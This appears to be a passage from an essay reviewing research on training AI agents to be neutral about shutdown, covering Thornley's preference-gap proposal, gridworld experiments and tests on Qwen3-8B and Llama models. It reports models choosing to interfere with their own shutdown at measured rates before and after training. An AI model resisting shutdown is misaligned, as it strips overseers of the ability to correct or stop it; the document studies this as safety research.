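An agent that maximises its expected score will interfere, but a neutral agent will not, because interfering lowers its score by one point whenever shutdown comes.

Gaps in an agent's preferences do not alone guarantee that it won't interfere with its shutdown. Suppose one of the agent's utility functions adds 10 points for a late shutdown and another adds 10 for an early one. Under the first function, interfering scores 13.5 and not interfering scores 10. Under the second, the scores are 9.5 and 12. The agent therefore has no preference between the two actions, so maximality allows it to interfere.

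Thornley therefore needs a separate premise that an agent with no preference between two lotteries will prefer not to give something up to shift probability between them. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) compare an agent that breaks this rule to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. The comparison is reasonable, and training may well discourage such waste. But the agent with two utility functions gains according to one of them when it interferes, so it is not obviously making that mistake.

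The argument also assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. If an agent could delay shutdown without giving anything up, it could do so without violating neutrality.

### How the training works

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to have such gaps by making them repeat the same task many times and lowering the reward for run lengths they had already chosen often. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns the agent

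λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, in which there is usually more to collect.

The agent cannot alternate between lengths, because it cannot tell which run it is in or remember what it chose before. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths and 64 runs, and the agent always collects as much as it can. It earns about 19 points if it chooses the same length every time, and about 67 on average if it tosses a fair coin before each run. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy in any series of two or more runs is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible given the length.

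In the main test, an agent moved around a small grid for four steps, or for eight if it pressed a button. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. Ten ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time, while ten agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time. The new agents scored 0.995 and the ordinary ones 0.199 on a measure of neutrality, which is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses both equally often.

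The new agents scored 0.900 for usefulness, compared with 0.936 for the ordinary ones. This loss is small, but usefulness here means only the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the run length it chose. An agent that always takes the long run and collects the best coin gets 3, while one that divides its runs equally between the two lengths averages 2.5. The measure leaves out this difference because an agent with the intended gaps does not count it as a loss, although someone who only wants as many coins as possible would.

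### What happened with larger models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the experiment with neural networks and tested them on 200 grids not used in training. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.742 for usefulness under each of two standard training algorithms, while ordinary agents scored 0.667 and 0.635. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. If so, the improvement does not show that gaps are useful in themselves, since other ways of adding randomness might help as much.

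They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 new cases, it took the best short option 564 times and the best long option the other 436 times. The values of the coins varied from case to case. If the model had been indifferent at one pair of values, it would have started to favour the better coin as the values changed, so its behaviour looks more like a gap in its preferences than indifference.

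A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested two larger models on 500 questions like the one about interfering with shutdown. The training had involved only choices without risk, so these questions tested whether its effects would carry over:

| Model | Average chance of interfering, before and after training | Questions where interfering was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
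| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training clearly moved both models in the intended direction, and it did more than make their choices more random, since both ended up well below 50 per cent. But a neutral agent should never give something up to interfere. If Qwen had a 30 per cent chance of interfering at every opportunity, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten opportunities. Developers could reduce this risk by always using the model's most likely answer, but the model would then stop choosing at random between run lengths, which is how these researchers define a lack of preference.

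Further tests changed how interfering affected the score. When it had no effect, Qwen was close to indifferent, which shows how much the proposal depends on resistance having a downside. When interfering improved the score for every shutdown time, Qwen favoured it, as it should. Llama remained reluctant and so passed up a gain that involved no trade-off. This is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring a sure loss in an AI system, but it happened because Llama had overgeneralised from its training, and the intended gaps in its preferences would not have caused it.

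The researchers suggest that AI companies could use the method in their existing training tasks by giving agents visible ways to change how long they run, such as asking for more time. They want the method to protect people even if an agent has learned bad goals. Teaching an agent to be reliably neutral may be as hard as teaching it good goals, though Thornley expects it to be easier because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward. The experiments do not yet compare the two, and their tasks are far simpler than those advanced agents now carry out.

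### Trades that the experiments leave out

None of these experiments offered a person or an AI system a series of trades designed to exploit a gap. Costa-Gomes and colleagues paid each winner for only one menu, so losses could not add up. An experimenter could test for a real loss by trying the Single-Souring Money Pump on people who cannot rank two headsets, charging them 50p for the second swap. Comparing them with people who called the headsets a tie would show whether gaps make the losing trade more likely.

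A similar test would work for people with protected values. An experimenter could offer them smaller and smaller reductions in some risk at the same price and see whether they ever stopped paying. The test would work poorly on systems trained on ranked rewards, because their designers usually build in a tolerance, and differences this small fall within it.

The test matters more for agents trained with Thornley's method, because someone might deliberately exploit a deployed system. Suppose an agent has a short run that would score 7. Someone offers to swap it for a long run that would score 10, and then to swap that for a short run that would score 6. If the agent tosses a fair coin each time it chooses between lengths, it will end up with the worse short run a quarter of the time.

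Thornley's policy and the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* both prevent this loss, but they require the agent to remember that it gave up the run scoring 7. The training method hides the agent's earlier choices from it, because otherwise the agent could alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random. A language model can usually see earlier trades in the same conversation, so it might still learn to refuse the last one. Developers would have to train or test for this refusal separately, and check that the model remains neutral about shutdown when it remembers what it has given up.
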